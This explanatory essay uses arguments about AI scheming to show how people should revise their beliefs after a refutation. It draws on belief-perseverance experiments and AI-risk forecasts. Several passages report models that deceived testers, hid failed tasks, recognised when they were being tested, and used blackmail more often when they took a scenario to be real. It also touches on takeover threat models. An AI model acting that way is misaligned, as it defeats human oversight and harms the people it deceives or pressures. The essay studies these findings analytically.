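Carlsmith thought that several other arguments for scheming also rely on counting, including the one about simplicity and the one in which gradient descent makes rough goals long-term. A reader who had given each of them its own Bayes factor should reduce those factors too. He also found the counting argument the most persuasive of the main ones he knew of, so its failure should lower a reader's expectations of the others more than the failure of a merely popular argument would.

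Some arguments for deceptive alignment don't depend on counting. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* (2024), a sceptic puts its likelihood at 0.1% to 1% and an advocate puts it at 40%. The advocate starts by pointing out that job seekers and politicians often misrepresent their motives when others are selecting among them. Someone persuaded by this should lower their credence in deceptive alignment very little when the counting argument fails, but they need to explain why an AI under selection would behave like a person.

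The weighted count can raise the reader's probability part of the way back. If it warrants a Bayes factor of 1.3, that probability rises from 11.1% to 14%.

### From deception to catastrophe

A scheming AI might never get an opportunity to act, and catastrophe could happen without scheming. Suppose the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if AI systems scheme and 5% if they don't (both figures are invented).

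| | Credence in scheming | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| With the counting argument | 20% | 10% |
| Without it | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| After later evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 | 27.3% | 11.8% |

Removing the argument lowers the reader's belief in scheming by one bit but their belief in catastrophe by only about 0.4 bits. The 5% covers dangers like those on Turner's list, and a reader who gives those dangers a higher probability will lower their belief in catastrophe by even less.

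### Deception in tests

The refutation dates from early 2024, and researchers have since looked for deception directly. In 2025 and 2026, AI laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported models that deceived people in tests, for example by hiding what they had done. They also found models that recognised when they were being tested. More reassuringly, some newer models misbehaved less than earlier ones. But if the newer models also recognise tests more often, they may be behaving better partly because they know they are being tested.

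The third row of the table assumes that such findings are three times as likely if AI systems scheme as if they don't. Whether that factor is right depends on how often systems that don't scheme would produce the same findings. Hubinger distinguishes scheming from ordinary dishonesty, such as when a model copies a coding mistake it has often seen people make, even though it could write correct code. Carlsmith expects careless human feedback to teach models to fake good behaviour, because people will sometimes reward the faking. A model that hides its failure at a task to get a better rating is deceptive, but it may have no plan beyond that task.

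The next table starts from the reader's 11.1% and shows how three invented findings would change it.

| Finding | Probability if the model schemes | Probability if it doesn't | Credence in scheming afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, and reasons about protecting its goals | 60% | 20% | 27.3% |
| It hides a failed task | 60% | 50% | 13.0% |
| It misbehaves openly in a test it has recognised | 20% | 40% | 5.9% |

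Bad conduct lowers the credence in the last row because a competent schemer would behave well in a test it recognised. Open misconduct therefore suggests some other fault, which may also be dangerous. Anthropic's blackmail tests come closer to the first row, since Claude Opus 4 used blackmail more often when it said the scenario was real. But this falls short of showing that a model behaved well throughout its training in order to gain power afterwards.

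Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that understands it is in training, cares about what happens after the current task, and plays along to gain power. A model that recognises tests has shown something close to the first trait, which most capable models may acquire whether or not they scheme.

Testers also look for deception deliberately, so readers should ask how often it occurred across all the scenarios the testers tried. Similar results from closely related models should not be counted as separate evidence.

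The counting argument also becomes less useful as researchers gather direct evidence of what training produces. It was a guess about what training favours, made when nobody could observe it. Carlsmith himself called theoretical arguments only "somewhat useful" and listed experiments that could replace them.

Experiments can't yet fully replace these arguments, because the systems tested are weaker than the ones the arguments are about. Hubinger expected testers to catch some early schemers by offering them fake opportunities to misbehave, so repeated failures to catch any should lower his credence in scheming. He expected such tests to stop working as models got better at recognizing them, and he warned that a model punished for deception might only learn to hide it better. If he is right, the most informative tests are those run on early models, before anyone has trained them to stop deceiving.

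## Errors people make in revising, and how to check for them

The calculations so far assume that someone who accepts a refutation can take away the support the argument gave. In experiments, people often agree that the evidence for a belief was worthless but still keep part of the belief.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. Each participant tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and heard that she had done well or badly. The experimenters later admitted that they had chosen the result at random beforehand. Participants understood this, but those who had heard good results still rated their ability higher than those who had heard bad ones. Other students who watched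 everything, including the admission, also kept their first impressions of the participant's ability, so vanity and hurt pride can't fully explain the effect.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested a belief about the world. Stanford undergraduates read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, and saw whether each had chosen the risky or the cautious option in five dilemmas. For half the students the successful firefighter took more risks, and for the other half he took fewer. Some students then learned that the researchers had invented the evidence and did not know how risk-taking was really related to success. Finally, everyone estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas.

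The table gives the average difference between those two estimates, in percentage points. A positive number means that the students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

| Group | Cases favoured risk-takers | Cases favoured the cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, not told | 41.8 | −10.9 | 52.7 |
| First experiment, told the evidence was invented | 31.7 | −5.5 | 37.2 |
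| Second experiment, not told | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Second experiment, told, no written explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Second experiment, told after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

In the first experiment, ten students who never saw the cases averaged 19.4. A complete correction would have brought both groups back to about that level, but 71% of the gap between them remained. The groups had only ten or twenty members each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in both experiments.

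### Why an explanation keeps a belief alive

Everyone in the first experiment who saw the cases had to write an explanation of the relationship. In the second experiment, the researchers asked only some to do so. About 45% of the gap remained among students who wrote nothing, and 84% among those who wrote an explanation.

Students who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a brave firefighter rescuing people while a timid one stood by. The other group wrote about the need to avoid foolhardy and impulsive action. Neither explanation mentions the two invented cases, so each sounds just as convincing after the cases are discredited. Anderson and colleagues compare this to a scientist who has worked out why early humans might have lived in a region, and still expects to find traces of them there after the original fossils turn out to be worthless. Some students worried that the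 experiment would fail because they thought the opposite view was too implausible for the other group to believe.

Keeping part of a belief after its evidence is refuted can be reasonable, because an invented case may draw attention to a real cause or remind someone of real evidence they had neglected. But these students came from the same university and ended up with opposite beliefs, depending on which story they were given. Anyone who finds that a conclusion still makes sense after a refutation should ask whether the opposite conclusion could have been made to seem just as sensible.

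A reader who accepted the argument from a sudden jump has probably imagined how one laboratory's system would escape and take over. That story may still feel likely after the reader has stopped expecting the jump that was supposed to make it likely. Likewise, a sceptic who worked out several reasons why AI progress would stall may go on expecting a stall after years of rapid progress. Writing out the best explanation for the opposite outcome is one way to check how much of the feeling comes from the story alone.

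Knowing about the effect may also help. Ross and colleagues found that talking with participants about how first impressions persist was usually enough to remove their mistaken beliefs about themselves.

### Corrections that only partly work

In a related finding that psychologists call the continued influence effect, people often keep relying on a false statement after it is corrected. In the usual experiment, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one corrects this. When asked afterwards what could have caused explosions during the fire, people often still mention the liquids. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that this happens even when people remember the correction, and even when they have been warned about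 the effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* notes that a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false statement, but often not to the level of people who never read it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a 2026 study of readers' eye movements, still treats the effect as well established.

Other studies show that corrections can work well. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led 52% of participants to believe in an event that had never happened to them. Right after the researchers explained the deception, 6.8% still believed in the event, and three days later 8% of those who replied did. *Debriefing works* found that a correction still held a week after a study of fake news, and that participants found the stories they had seen debunked less believable than new fake ones. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher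 Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, participants who learned that an accused scientist was innocent generally thought at least as well of the scientist as people who had never heard the accusation.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports three experiments with 1,718 participants that found substantial evidence against another worry, that a correction spreads a false claim by repeating it.

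*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that negative misinformation still affected people's attitudes after a correction, while positive misinformation did not. The corrections were equally strong, but the negative claims had a larger effect to begin with. If the same is true of arguments about AI, people may retain more belief from a refuted alarming argument than from a refuted reassuring one, though this is a guess from one study of a different subject.

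*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* reports that brief corrections are especially likely to fail on partisan topics where people already have strong beliefs. The researchers returned people to the beliefs they started with by giving them a full correction and then having them affirm that the content was false. A reader who accepts a refutation could do something similar by writing down which step of the argument fails.

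In the earlier example, an argument had raised the reader from 12% to 30%, and they should return to 12% if the refutation is certain. If they kept 45% of the increase, as the students who wrote no explanation did, they would stop at about 20%. If they kept 84%, they would stop at about 27%. Nobody has shown that these percentages apply to AI risk. The experiments also used worthless evidence, whereas a flawed argument often still gives some support to its conclusion. A reader who stops above 12% may therefore have a good reason, but they should be able to explain it.

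### Reciting the same reasons

People can also protect a belief by going back over the reasons they already had for it. Yudkowsky gives an example in *One Argument Against An Army*, where the imaginary country of Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of causing meteor strikes. Freedonia suspects Sylvania because the meteors fell near the Sylvanian border, Sylvania's stock markets behaved strangely beforehand, and its ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance".

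Someone has three reasons to believe that Sylvania is guilty. The believer hears the objection that Sylvania does billions of dinars' worth of trade with Freedonia, repeats the three reasons, decides that they outweigh the one objection, and keeps the belief. The believer then hears that Sylvania has no space programme, repeats the same three reasons, and reaches the same conclusion. After many such objections the believer feels more certain than before, although all the new evidence has pointed the other way.

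As an invented example, suppose the believer started at even odds and each of the three reasons doubled them, giving odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Suppose also that each objection is independent of the others and halves the odds. The table compares the correct response with two mistakes.

| Objections heard | Counts everything once | Forgets all but the latest objection | Counts the three reasons again each time |
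|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| One | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Two | 67% | 80% | 99.2% |
| Three | 50% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Four | 33% | 80% | 99.95% |

The mistake in the third column is probably more common, because it feels like fair-mindedness. The believer considers the objections one at a time, admits that each has some force, and correctly finds that it can't outweigh three good reasons, even though the four objections together do.

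Refutations can make this mistake worse. Suppose someone believes in AI risk because of the sudden jump, the counting argument and competition between companies. When a critic refutes the jump, the believer replies that this still leaves the counting argument and competition. When another critic refutes the counting argument, the believer replies that this still leaves the jump and competition. Each reply sounds reasonable, but only competition is left. If each argument had doubled the odds, as in the table, the believer should have gone from 89% to 67%.

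A sceptic makes the same mistake by answering every new finding about AI by saying that people have always predicted the end of the world. That history may deserve some weight, but repeating it is no reason to give it more.

People can cite their remaining reasons to explain why a belief has fallen only to 80%. They can also add a reason if they remember one they had never taken into account. But reasons they had already counted don't justify leaving the belief unchanged.

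### How little the forecasters moved

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together sceptical and concerned forecasters, who moved only slightly towards each other in eight weeks. The gap between the two groups' median estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, measured in log odds, narrowed from about 8.4 bits to 7.7. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

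Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

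Much of the disagreement concerned things that nobody will be able to observe by 2030, so it would be unfair to conclude that both groups were stubborn. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

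Another of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Updating because peers have updated can be sensible, since they may have learned something. But if two friends each become more worried because the other has, they are counting the same evidence twice.

Experts in other fields don't often give up their theories after collaborating with opponents either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

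The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project with sceptics and concerned forecasters, has since surveyed a larger panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition includes disasters that humanity would survive and excludes a loss of control that killed few people, so the figures aren't estimates of how likely the conclusion is to be true.

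| Catastrophe by | Median expert, if AI progress is slow | Median expert, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming either scenario, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

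With these figures, an estimate can change a lot without any argument about the danger of AI succeeding or failing. Suppose a forecaster accepts the two figures for 2050, treats the scenarios as the only possibilities, and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely. Their overall estimate is 2%. If a year of fast progress persuades them that the rapid scenario is 75% likely, their overall estimate doubles to 4%.

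### A revision from 3.38% to 17.42%

In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum explained why their P(doom), the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, a sixfold increase in the odds. From those two numbers alone, a reader might assume that the contributor had come across a powerful new argument or a lot of alarming evidence.

Both estimates came from a two-stage model. The first stage lists eleven claims, each of which would be a reason not to expect doom if it were true. Examples are that very capable AI isn't coming soon and that intelligence brings moral goodness with it. The contributor gave each claim a probability and calculated the chance of doom from those probabilities. The second stage lowers the result to allow for considerations the claims leave out, such as other people's opinions.

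The first stage had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%. AI had continued to improve quickly, and some systems had done things they admitted were wrong, which made the contributor doubt that intelligence brings goodness. But a series of serious but not catastrophic incidents suggested that the dangers would appear gradually and that people would react to them. The contributor had therefore largely stopped fearing a sudden jump, which lowered the estimate, though other changes more than offset this.

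The second stage had changed much more. In the first version, it cut 37.5% to 3.38%. The contributor had felt that 37.5% was far too high, and had reduced it because past predictions of doom had failed, because superforecasters gave low estimates, and because AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed. A year later the contributor dropped the first and third of these reasons and gave the superforecasters less weight. The new estimate is an average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on the contributor's own figure:

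0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

We can separate the two changes by combining each version of the first stage with each version of the second. In the lower left figure, we apply the old reduction to the odds as a single factor.

| Result of the eleven claims | With the old reduction | With the new average |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (first version) | 3.38% | 15.5% |
| 42.2% (second version) | about 4.1% | 17.42% |

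The new evidence about the eleven claims would by itself have raised the old estimate by less than one point, while changing the second stage alone would have raised it by about twelve. The second stage accounts for 87% to 95% of the total increase, depending on which change we make first.

The contributor acknowledges that the result also depends heavily on the choice of average. Averaging the log odds, with the same 60% and 40% weights, gives about 4.9% instead of 17.4%. Neither method is obviously correct, and the choice between them changes the result more than everything the contributor learned about the eleven claims in a year.

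Some of the contributor's reasons for changing the second stage are better than others. Our survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody could look back on a previous human extinction. But many failed predictions were of disasters that some people would have survived, and their failure is still evidence about how reliable such predictions are. The contributor also points out that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025. That is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of AI's abilities, though they may still be right about how hard it is to kill a tenth of humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall, which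 doesn't settle whom to trust about 2050.

If warnings from developers and officials would have been a reason to worry, their silence had to be at least slightly reassuring. The contributor now gives that silence no weight because insiders may ignore a danger or accept it. By that reasoning, the warnings many insiders have since issued should also count for little.

The second stage also determines how much a refutation matters. Suppose a critic refuted an argument behind one of the contributor's judgements, and the result of the eleven claims fell by a third, from 42.2% to 28.1%. With the new average, the final estimate would fall 5.6 points, from 17.4% to 11.8%. With the old reduction, it would fall 1.9 points, from 4.1% to 2.2%. How far someone should update on a refutation therefore depends on how they combine their own reasoning with other people's opinions, as well as on the argument.

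The contributor first lowered the estimate because it seemed too high. Correcting a wrong model is fine, but a person who adjusts a model until the answer looks right will get roughly the answer they already believed. It is safer to choose the method before calculating the result and, as the contributor did, to report a change of method separately from new evidence.

### A checklist

1. Before reading a refutation, write down your credence in the conclusion, what you mean by the conclusion, and what supports it. Note which supports depend on the argument under attack, and how you combine your own view with other people's. If you later want to say that you never relied on the argument, you can check whether it was on the list.

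2. State in advance what you would believe if the argument failed and what you would believe if it survived. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person at 25% who thinks a certain finding is 20% likely. The finding would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of those two figures is 25%, as it should be. If yours doesn't match your present credence, at least one of your numbers is wrong.

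3. Count each effect once. Reasons that were already on the list can't make up for the loss of another. If your fallback credence already allows for what the failure of a famous argument suggests about the others, don't reduce it again for that. Treat several refutations of the same step as one.

4. Imagine that an equally good refutation had hit an argument for the other side, and write down how far you would have moved. If you would have halved the odds in one case and called the other a minor technicality, find the difference between the two arguments that justifies this, or change one of the answers.
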